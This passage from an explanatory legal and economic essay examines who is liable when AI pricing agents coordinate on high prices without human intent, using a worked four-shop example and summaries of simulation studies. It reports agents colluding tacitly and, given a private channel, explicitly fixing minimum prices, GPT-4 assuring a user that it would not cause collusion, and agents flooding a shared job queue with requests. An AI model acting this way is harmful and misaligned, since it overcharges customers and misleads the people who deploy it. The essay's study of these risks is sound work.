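# Liability for harmful coordination by AI agents that no human agreed to or intended

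## The legal problem and a worked example

Firms increasingly hand decisions about pricing, trading and purchasing to AI agents, and agents run by separate firms interact in the same markets. These agents can harm other people through emergent coordination, meaning combined behaviour that no human designed, agreed to or intended. This is awkward for the law because the rules most likely to apply, in competition, securities and tort law, developed around human wrongdoers. A judge looks for an agreement between rivals, a guilty state of mind or a careless act, and may find none of these even when agents have caused a large loss.

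### Agents, deployers and developers

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, adapts when outcomes are uncertain, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, doing things on the web or delegating tasks to other agents.

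A shop could set older pricing software to stay one percent below the cheapest rival, and anyone who read that instruction knew what the software would do. With an agent, the shop states a goal in ordinary language ("make as much profit as you can over the year") and lets the agent choose the strategy.

The developer is the firm that trains or builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the firm or person that uses the agent for its own ends. An agent often has more than one developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "downstream AI developer" for someone who builds on models or systems that others created. For example, an AI company might train a language model, a software vendor might turn it into a pricing tool, and a shop might subscribe to the tool. The AI company and the vendor are developers, and the shop is the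 deployer. The shop picks the goal and keeps the profit, but the vendor probably knows more about how the tool behaves. Neither can normally see the inner workings of the agents that rival shops run.

### What a court looks for

Competition law leaves a seller fairly free to choose its own prices. In cartel cases, it punishes agreements, which are mutual commitments between separate firms and may be informal and unwritten. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act refers to a contract, combination or conspiracy. The UK equivalent covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of cooperation without a formal deal. Rivals may also keep prices high just by watching and reacting to each other. Economists call this tacit collusion, and without an agreement it usually falls outside cartel law, however much it costs buyers.

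Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the main US provision protecting people who trade shares and other financial instruments from fraud. It covers manipulative or deceptive conduct. Courts also require scienter, meaning intent or in some cases recklessness, so an honest mistake that moves the market is not fraud.

Tort law deals with civil wrongs outside contract, and it has two main routes to liability. Under negligence, a person who owes the victim a duty of care pays for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver runs a red light and injures someone. Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm even after taking every sensible precaution. This rule applies to someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock next to a house. On either route, the victim must also prove causation, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without the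 defendant's act, and must have suffered a kind of loss that tort law compensates.

That last condition matters a great deal for pricing agents because the harm they cause is financial. Pure economic loss is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. In an example from Farnsworth (2016), *The Economic Loss Rule*, a trucker misjudges the height of a bridge and brings it down, and a nearby restaurant loses customers and revenue. The trucker was clearly negligent, but the restaurant generally cannot recover its loss. Farnsworth makes a similar distinction for products. Anyone injured by an exploding toaster is entitled to tort damages, but the buyer of a toaster that won't toast has to rely on contract law.

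Some US courts have stretched such cases into a general rule that nobody recovers in tort for negligently caused economic loss. Farnsworth, the reporter for the economic-harm volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, thinks that version is wrong because it has too many exceptions. Clients, for example, regularly recover money from careless lawyers and accountants. He defends a narrower rule that there is no tort liability for pure economic loss that results from negligence in negotiating or performing a contract. One reason is that people who have a contract, or could easily have made one, can use it to protect themselves. The other, which better explains the bridge case, is that one careless act can cause financial loss to an indefinite number of people. He rejects the idea that losing money is simply less serious than other losses.

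### Four shops

Suppose four shops sell similar goods that cost them $10 per unit. Customers buy a total of 10,000 × (22 − price) units a month, so each $1 increase in price reduces monthly sales by 10,000 units.

The competitive price is 12 dollars, which each shop would charge if it did the best it could against the other three without coordination. It is above cost because the goods are similar rather than identical, and some customers will pay a little more at the shop they prefer. A single owner of all four shops would instead choose the price that maximizes (price − 10) × 10,000 × (22 − price). That expression peaks halfway between 10 and 22, so the joint-monopoly price is 16 dollars.

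Now each shop lets its own AI agent set its price and instructs the agent to maximise long-run profit. The agents can see rivals' posted prices. They exchange no messages, and the owners never discuss prices with each other. After a period of adjustment, all four agents charge 15, although no person planned this.

| Price per unit | Units sold a month | Profit per unit | Joint profit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
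| $12 (competitive) | 100,000 | $2 | $200,000 |
| $15 (where the agents settle) | 70,000 | $5 | $350,000 |
| $16 (joint monopoly) | 60,000 | $6 | $360,000 |

The overcharge is the price paid minus the competitive price, multiplied by the number of units bought. Here it is 3 dollars on each of 70,000 units, or 210,000 dollars a month and 2.52 million dollars a year. If the shops have equal market shares, each shop's customers overpay by 630,000 dollars a year.

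The shops gain less than that. Their joint profit rises by 150,000 dollars a month, or 1.8 million a year, which is 450,000 per shop. The difference is the profit of 2 dollars per unit that they used to earn on 30,000 units a month they no longer sell. If a court made each shop hand over its extra profit, that shop's customers would still be 180,000 dollars a year short.

Even the overcharge understates the damage, because it counts only people who still buy at 15 dollars. Those who would have bought at 12 dollars and now go without lose another 45,000 dollars a month with this demand curve (on average, half of the 3-dollar increase for each of the 30,000 lost sales). They have no receipt and would struggle to bring a claim under almost any rule.

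The figures are invented and somewhat severe. The agents capture 150,000 of the 160,000 dollars a month that a perfect cartel could have added, or about 94 percent. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated four-seller markets in which language models set prices without communicating. On the same measure, markets made up entirely of Claude agents reached 79 percent, those made up entirely of Gemini agents reached 72 percent, and markets of GPT agents reached zero.

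### Why each body of law hesitates

If the four owners had agreed on 15 themselves, the competition case against them would be easy, even if they had then left the pricing to software. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had colluded by agreeing not to undercut each other on Amazon and then using pricing software to carry out the agreement.

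Here the owners never met to fix prices. Each can truthfully say that he bought a tool on his own and told it to make money. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the CMA accepts that advanced systems with a profit goal may learn to reach coordinated outcomes without any human intent to collude. It also accepts that the UK's main cartel prohibition applies only so far as the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that with pricing bots there may be "neither a mind to probe for intent nor communication to trace back" to a person's decision.

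In the UK, the CMA may be able to use a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing that the businesses reached any common understanding. But this would repair the market only from then on, and would not refund the customers who have already paid 15.

Securities law does not cover shops, but the problem also arises there if the shops are replaced with four trading firms and the goods with shares. The firms' agents settle, again without messages, on a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Investors lose a little on every trade. Yet every quote is genuine and the firms honour it, so it is hard to point to a deception. It is also hard to show scienter, because nobody at the firms knew about the wider gap or wanted it.

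The customers might try negligence, but they would first have to show that the harm was foreseeable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should reasonably have expected it, neither may be liable, and that courts have so far decided little about what people should expect of agents. This obstacle looks temporary, because once a national competition authority has publicly warned businesses that pricing agents could learn to coordinate, a shop can hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

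The kind of loss is a more lasting obstacle. Each customer accepted a price of 15 and got the goods, and nobody suffered injury or property damage. This is pure economic loss between two parties to a contract, which is close to the core case where Farnsworth thinks negligence claims should fail. Each customer's loss is also small, at 36 dollars a year for someone who buys a unit every month. Strict liability would make the argument about care irrelevant, but courts have traditionally reserved it for things like explosives, wild animals and defective products, and an agent that earns its owner more money is not defective in any ordinary sense.

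Causation is less of a barrier than it might seem, since each shop did charge its own customers 15. But it is complicated, because each shop's agent could hold that price only because the other three agents held it too. All four shops therefore contributed to each customer's loss, though three of them never dealt with that customer.

Treating an agent's acts as those of the firm that uses it would change very little for the four shops. UK consumer law already works roughly this way. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA told businesses that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". But attribution only determines who is responsible for an illegal act, and charging 15 has not yet been shown to be illegal. If a court treated every price as though the owner had typed it in by hand, it would have four owners who each watched the others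 and charged 15 without any agreement. That is ordinary tacit collusion, which cartel law mostly does not prohibit when humans do it.

### Three kinds of rule that need neither agreement nor intent

Outcome-based liability attaches to a harmful effect, whatever process or state of mind produced it, so the shops would be liable for charging 15 when competition would have led to a price of 12. A design duty governs how an agent may behave, or how firms must build, test, limit and supervise it, so a shop might be liable for running an agent that nobody had tested against other pricing agents. Deployer strict liability makes the firm that deployed the agent pay for the harm it causes, however careful the firm was, so the shops would owe their customers the 2.52 million even if they had tested their agents thoroughly.

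The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on economic policy, suggests that liability may need to shift from the traditional focus on intent to responsibility for design choices, oversight and reducing risk. It has also recommended asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did.

The example gives the competitive price as 12, but in a real market someone has to estimate it. If the true figure is 14, the yearly overcharge falls from 2.52 million dollars to 840,000. Outcome-based liability depends directly on that estimate. Deployer strict liability depends on it too, since a price of 15 counts as harm only by comparison with some lower price that customers should have had. A regulator enforcing a design duty doesn't need the estimate to check whether a firm ran its tests, but four agents may each pass their tests and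 still all end up charging 15.

### Harms other than high prices

Agents can also do collective damage in ways other than overpricing, which is the best-studied case and has convenient arithmetic. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), which describes a "liability gap" where agents break the law without human intent, lists the 2010 Flash Crash in the US stock market among its examples. High-frequency trading algorithms reacted to one another and contributed to a rapid crash of about a trillion dollars.

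Agents can also deplete a resource they share, which Hammond and colleagues include among the risks of systems with many agents. A computing service can fail in a similar way if hundreds of firms' agents each retry a request whenever a server is slow. Each retry is reasonable on its own, but together they keep the server down.

These cases only partly fit the four-shop pattern. When a server fails, there is no overcharge to calculate, and there may be no extra profit to hand back. The deployers may also be among the victims, because a firm whose agent helped set off a crash can lose as much as anyone else.

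## How AI agents come to coordinate without being told to

The four shops' agents moved from 12 dollars to 15 without exchanging a message, and no owner told them to cooperate. Researchers have found several ways agents can coordinate without being told to. Agents can learn by trial and error that rivals answer a price cut with cuts of their own. One seller can tune its prices to another seller's fixed learning rule and push both prices up without threatening anyone. Agents built on the same model can arrive at the same price because they process the same information in the same way. Agents that can message each other may agree on a price. A court would find quite different evidence in each case.

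### The collusion index

Many of these experiments report their results on a common scale, the collusion index:

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn what they would earn under competition, and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of all the shops would. For the four shops it is 150,000 / 160,000, or about 0.94.

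The index measures sellers' profits, which can be a poor guide to what customers lose. Suppose the agents overshot and charged 17 dollars. They would sell 50,000 units at a profit of 7 dollars each, earning the same 350,000 dollars a month as at 15, so the index would still be 0.94 although every customer paid 2 dollars more. At 20 dollars the joint profit would fall back to the competitive 200,000 and the index would be 0, as if the shops were competing hard. Something like this happened in Lee's simulations, where markets of GPT agents scored zero even though the agents weren't competing, because their prices had drifted above the monopoly level and driven customers away.

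### Learning to punish price cuts

At 15 dollars each shop sells 17,500 units and earns 87,500 dollars a month. Suppose one shop cut its price to 14, took customers from the other three, and sold 30,000 units. It would earn 120,000 dollars that month, a gain of 32,500. If the other agents then dropped to 12 for a month and the first shop had to follow, it would earn only the competitive 50,000 dollars that month, 37,500 less than at 15. Overall, the cut would lose the shop 5,000 dollars. An agent that predicts this response will stay at 15.

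Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme, and many of them won't describe high prices as collusion unless one is present. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple software can discover such a scheme by itself. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, each column is a price, and each cell holds the long-run profit the program expects from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates the cell it has just used:

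new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The δ term lets the program learn about punishment. If a price cut earns a lot today but leads the rival to charge little afterward, the program lowers its estimate for that cut. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to whichever price has the best estimate.

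In the main experiment, two sellers chose among 15 prices, and a "situation" was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Each session ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Across a wide range of settings, the average index was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

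The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases both returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program that made the first cut lost money by it. Programs that had no memory of past prices or put little weight on the future priced close to competitively, as one would expect if punishment was keeping prices high.

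An obvious weakness of the Q-learning research is that the programs learn slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years in a shop that changed its price every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, argues that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm, and only when its competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Profits began to rise long before the programs settled, but when trained programs met new partners, the profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 before recovering. The critique is a persuasive argument against worrying about Q-learning in ordinary shops, but it applies much less to language models, which need no training in the market.

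### Language models that fear a price war

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 into nearly the same two-seller market. In each of 300 periods, each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself, and then chose a price. The prompt instructed it in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. It did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer.

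The experimenters compared two prompts over 21 runs each. In the first, they told the agent to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with joint profits close to a monopoly's. Agents given the first prompt also answered correctly, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the difference wasn't due to knowledge.

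The agents kept prices up, and their notes sometimes mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The agents also tended to follow their rival's last price up or down, which looks like rewarding increases and punishing cuts.

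Two further findings cast doubt on controlling agents through their instructions. In theory, a seller who cares less about the future should collude less, because punishment for undercutting rivals comes later. But when the experimenters told agents to prefer earlier profits, average prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. And when someone asked GPT-4 directly whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. A careful shop owner could get that assurance and still end up overcharging customers.

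Later work has mostly confirmed the effect, though its size varies. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the more profit-focused prompt. Average profits corresponded to an index of about 0.43, well above zero but lower than with GPT-4. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1. With the same prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price was slightly below the competitive one.

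The effect also appears in markets where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found that language models held back output, sometimes enough to raise the price to twice the competitive level. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms that could each make two products divided the market, each withdrawing from the product the other could make more cheaply. An investigator looking for suspiciously similar prices could easily miss such a division.

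### Would anyone actually retaliate?

A seller that only wants the most profit this month will usually lower its price somewhat when a rival does, because its own best price has changed. Prices that move together therefore do not prove that one seller is punishing another. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, designed a test to distinguish punishment from this ordinary response. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next move with what it did in the original. Both versions used the same random numbers as far as possible, so nearly all of the difference came from the cut.

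If two sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, the other matches the cut in full by also dropping to 1.63. Tran and Yu calculated that a seller in this market that was not trying to punish a cut would match between 29 and 44 percent of it. Q-learning programs lowered their prices by 130 percent of the cut, which confirms the finding of Calvano and colleagues. By contrast, only one of the nine language models working only from a prompt in the pricing game punished cuts.

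Some of the other agents were following crude rules. A small model called Qwen3-8B priced far above the monopoly level, but close to it after the experimenters multiplied every amount of money by ten. This only changed the units, so a seller that understands its market should have kept its price the same relative to the monopoly level. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

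This result is compatible with Fish and colleagues' finding, because an agent can keep its price high when it predicts retaliation, even if its rival would never retaliate. Two such agents would both avoid cutting prices for no good reason, and their customers would pay more.

Tran and Yu produced almost exactly this situation by training a very small model in two ways. When it trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high but not to respond to cuts. When it trained against a rival that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts. They paired each version with a copy of itself, and both pairs earned about 96 percent of the extra profit available to a cartel. In the first pair, either seller could have gained by undercutting, but neither did. In the second, large cuts lost money because the other seller matched them, although this pattern appeared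 in only four of nine training runs.

So identical prices and profits can come from agents that punish and from agents that don't. Customers of the four shops pay 15 dollars either way, but a rule that defines the wrong as retaliation would cover only one of these pairs. Most of the prompted models failed to punish. The only one that did was GPT-5.2, which is stronger than most of the open models in the test, and it matched price cuts in full. This evidence is thin, because it comes from eight sessions and only two of them had cartel-like prices, but it does not suggest that better models will be less harmful.

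### Exploiting a rival's learning rule

High prices can arise even when both sellers are doing well and neither makes or fears a threat. The argument depends on the concept of regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned with a different pricing choice, given what the others did. A "no-regret" learning rule guarantees that, over time, the seller earns about as much on average as it would have with the best single fixed price. Such a rule seems innocent because it only learns from experience.

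In a made-up market, two sellers, A and B, offer goods that cost nothing to make. One customer comes each day, will pay up to 10 dollars, and buys from whoever is cheaper. A uses a no-regret rule. B flips a coin every morning and charges 10 dollars on heads and 4 on tails.

If A charges $3.99, it sells every day and earns $3.99 a day. If it charges $9.99, it sells only when B's coin lands heads, but it earns about $5 a day on average. A's rule will therefore settle on $9.99. B sells on the other days at $4 and earns $2 a day on average. The customer pays about $7 on average, although ordinary competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

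B could charge 9.98 every day and take all the sales for a while. But A's rule would then learn to charge less, B would have to follow, and soon neither would earn much. B earns more by leaving A a reason to keep its price high. B never reacts to A's price, so it is hard to call its pricing a threat.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. If one seller commits to any no-regret rule, and the second then picks any pricing strategy that earns it at least as much as random prices would, both end up with a fixed share of what a monopolist would earn. The proven share is small, but the paper's numerical work suggests prices of at least 74 percent of the monopoly price. In one version, neither seller could gain by switching algorithms, so the high prices are not a mistake that someone will eventually correct.

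The theorem covers two sellers and a fixed number of customers, and it requires one seller to optimise against the other. When both sellers use common no-regret rules in the simplest version of the market, prices fall to the competitive level. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found a similar result when they paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Prices ended at the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve one unusual program.

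Adding language models changed this. When they competed against simple rules, such as always undercutting the last price, they quickly began to set high prices, and the rules' prices rose to follow. This resembles what the theorem describes, and it is an ordinary business situation, in which one shop runs a capable new agent while its neighbour still uses an old repricing tool.

Bichler and colleagues also found that the result depends on how a firm sets up its agent. Agents that chose a price every period after seeing the full record of rivals' prices could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their plans occasionally moved gradually towards competitive prices. A shop owner might choose one design over the other just to save on computing costs.

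### The same model in every shop

Suppose all four shops subscribe to agents built on the same model. The agents see the same posted prices and have the same goal, so all four try raising their price from 12 dollars to 13 at the same time. Total sales fall to 90,000 units, but joint profit rises to 270,000 dollars, and each shop's monthly profit goes from 50,000 to 67,500. Each agent treats the increase as a success and may well try 14 dollars next, although it hasn't observed what would have happened if it had raised its price alone or stayed at 12 while the others went up.

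Here the agents run the same experiment at the same time and misread the result. They don't punish each other, and strictly speaking they have no strategy towards each other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe earlier work showing this for identical programs with no randomness. Because these programs always move together, they can never observe the benefit of undercutting.

Language models are partly random, but they can still behave in strikingly similar ways. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

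Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. The agents could not communicate directly, but they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic describes this as collusion and attributes it to the agents' similarity. That is plausible, but very different sellers also match prices they can see. Anthropic published no profit figures for the game, so it cannot be placed on the collusion index.

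Similarity among agents can also cause damage where nobody is selling anything. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often is a sensible way for one agent to get served, but hardly any are served when all of them do it. Nobody gained from this, and it would be strange to call it a cartel.

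Identical agents reliably make the same choice, but that choice isn't always to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Anthropic's agents all betrayed each other at the same time and lowered their own scores. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude, but still to be more alike than people are.

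### Agents that message each other

When Anthropic gave the agents in the pricing game a private channel, they soon began colluding. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on which part of the market each would serve. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

No human had asked for this, so it is still emergent coordination, but it leaves a written record that closely resembles the minutes of a cartel meeting. The silent agents in the other experiments left no such record. Fish and colleagues deliberately let their agents communicate only through prices. They point to a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models also used the communication available to them to collude, and suggest that the effects in real markets might therefore be stronger than in their own experiment.

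A ban on communication between agents that is broad enough to prevent price fixing could make failures like the overloaded job queue more likely, because the agents in that case lacked communication. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could settle on rules for using a common resource, but agents could also use that forum to fix prices.

### When the sellers are different

Real shops differ from each other much more than the sellers in most of these experiments do, and some researchers think these differences will usually break up coordination. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran pricing agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied one thing at a time. Two agents instructed to maximise profit over a long period charged 22 percent more than the competitive price.

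| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and in information weakened coordination considerably, as did adding a fourth and fifth seller. A difference in model size barely affected it, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. By comparison, the four shops' agents raise the price by 25 percent.

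Buying agents from different companies is not necessarily enough to protect customers. Lee tested this in markets of four sellers with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, using the cheapest model from each company and as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets where every seller used the same model. Only the market with one seller of each kind had a significantly lower collusion index than the average single-model market.

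Which models were in a market mattered more than how many different models there were. Gemini started with the highest prices, and adding it tended to make a market more collusive. Claude started lower and cut its prices when rivals did, and adding it tended to make a market less collusive. In a market of four sellers, two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling.

The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest, because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' goals and the data they could see, while Lee varied the agents' developers and gave every agent the same goal and data. If four shops each told a different company's agent to make as much money as possible over the year, and all could see each other's prices, their market would be closer to Lee's.

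Lee also found that Gemini, the seller that pushed prices up, earned the least of the three models that colluded. The others charged a few cents less and took its customers, and it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. If a court made the price leader pay for all the harm, the firms that had profited more would pay nothing.

### Petrol stations and online shops

These results all come from very simple simulated markets. Costs are constant, the same sellers meet hundreds of times, and in most of the experiments nobody new can enter. When Calvano and colleagues let a seller come and go at random, the index fell below 0.60 and many price cuts became profitable. The experiments therefore leave open whether anything similar happens outside a simulation.

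The best evidence is from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became available. Stations that adopt software may also differ from others in ways that affect their profits, so the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

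In an earlier working paper from the same project, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted it and did not change when only one did.

That pattern suggests that the software changed how stations competed. If it had only predicted demand better, stations with no local rivals would have benefited too, as would a station that was the only one of a pair to adopt. But the researchers worked from prices and could not observe the programs or the owners' reasons for buying them. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. The programs may have learned to coordinate by themselves, but the margins would look the same if some owners had bought them expecting softer competition,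 or if a supplier had designed its product with that in mind.

Online retail raises the same difficulty. As early as 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing, according to research that Calvano and colleagues cite. Lee notes that a 2022 study by Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Price data can't establish much more than that, because a human could have written a rule that produces the same pattern.

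Both markets adopted their software before language-model agents were in commercial use. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have since adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues consider such deployments too recent to provide much public data. So far, field studies have shown that automated pricing can raise what people pay, and in laboratory experiments language models have done this without any human wanting them to. Establishing what a particular owner wanted would require reading the instructions the owner gave the agent, and in the experiments the only goal in those instructions was profit.

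## Competition law: when coordination counts as an agreement

Telling an agent to make money is legal, and so is charging $15 for something that costs $10. Customers who sued the four shops under Section 1 of the Sherman Act would have to prove that the shops agreed with each other to restrain trade. US courts have spent more than a century deciding what counts as proof of such an agreement, almost always in cases where people chose the prices.

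### From matching prices to an agreement

Courts describe an agreement in several roughly equivalent phrases, such as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The economist Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, points out that these phrases all refer to a mental state, a mutual understanding among firms that they will restrict competition.

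Plaintiffs can seldom prove a mental state directly, so courts let them rely on circumstantial evidence. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the usual method. Plaintiffs start with parallel conduct, such as several firms raising prices at about the same time. Because firms can do that independently, plaintiffs also need "plus factors", extra facts that point to an agreement. The court lists three main kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as rivals exchanging assurances.

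The customers of the four silent shops could easily show parallel conduct. They could also show a motive, since the shops jointly earn an extra $150,000 a month. And they could argue that each shop acted against its own interests by staying at $15 when it could have taken customers from the others at $14. But the Third Circuit is wary of motive and self-interest as evidence in markets with few sellers, where they may show only that the sellers watch each other. A shop that expects a price cut to start a price war can sensibly stay at $15 without any agreement with the others.

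The customers would then need signs of a traditional conspiracy, and the shops, which didn't communicate with each other, left none. The customers' lawyers might find remarks about avoiding price wars in the agents' private notes, like those Fish and colleagues found in their experiments. But those notes couldn't have reassured the shops' rivals, who never read them.

A complaint only has to make an agreement plausible. To win, plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, and Harrington observes that successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of overt communication. Price fixing among rivals is illegal per se, which means that once plaintiffs prove it, courts conclusively presume that it unreasonably restrained competition. So the four shops may lawfully charge $15 if they reach that price by watching each other, but they could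 face prosecution if their owners agreed on it by phone.

Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, attributes this odd result to the difficulty of proving and remedying tacit collusion. Similar prices are ambiguous evidence. If the shops' wholesale cost rose from $10 to $13, for example, all four might charge $15 while competing as hard as ever. A court that found tacit collusion would also have no good remedy. It could order the shops to charge $12, which would make the judge a price regulator, or forbid them to post their prices, which would hurt customers who compare shops. Some scholars would ban tacit collusion anyway, which amounts to outcome-based liability.

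### Concerted practices in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices". Since the 1970s, the EU's Court of Justice has described concerted practices as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. This covers more than the US idea of a commitment, but it still requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms, so a firm may independently adapt to what its rivals do. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the court held that parallel prices alone prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

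In *Eturas* (2016), the contact was a single message from the administrator of a shared booking system through which Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays. The message announced a 3 percent cap on online discounts. The system then applied the cap, though an agency could take extra steps to offer a bigger discount. The Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that agencies aware of the message had joined a concerted practice. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, by reporting the message to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of regularly exceeding the cap. But the Court would not infer that an agency knew the message's content merely because the message had been sent.

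The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how the Commission applies Article 101 to dealings between rivals, compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's direction or control. A firm therefore can't escape liability for illegal pricing by arguing that software chose the price. The comparison makes the firm responsible for the software's pricing, but it doesn't turn lawful conduct into a concerted practice. The four silent shops post prices for customers to see and have no other contact, so Article 101 probably doesn't reach them either.

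One message between the agents could make their coordination count as an agreement. EU courts presume that a firm which learns a rival's plans and stays in the market takes those plans into account. If only the agent read the message, the owner might argue that he was unaware of it, as some of the Lithuanian travel agencies did in *Eturas*. The Commission's comparison with employees suggests that this argument would fail. The owner would also struggle to use the defences in *Eturas*, since he can hardly distance himself from a message he has never seen.

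### Four ways to collude with software

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke sort algorithmic collusion into four scenarios, ranging from software that carries out a human cartel's agreement to software that learns to coordinate by itself.

| Scenario | How prices rise | Position under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Illegal, like any other cartel |
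| Hub-and-spoke | Rivals give their pricing to the same outside program | Depends on evidence connecting the rivals to each other |
| Predictable agent | Each firm programs its own software to follow rivals' increases or punish their cuts | Generally lawful if each firm acts alone |
| Digital eye (self-learning agent) | Each firm's software learns that high prices pay | Most scholars assume it is lawful |

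The poster sellers whom the CMA caught on Amazon were a messenger case, because they used software to carry out a price agreement they had made themselves. The four shops that did not communicate are a digital-eye case, in which pricing software coordinates without any human agreement. Agents that write to each other are hard to place on the scale, because the agents agree on prices but no human does.

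Most of the important litigation has been about hub-and-spoke arrangements. The hub is a supplier or agent that deals with every competitor, the spokes are the competitors, and the rim is an agreement among them. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts with the hub, which courts usually judge under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

### RealPage

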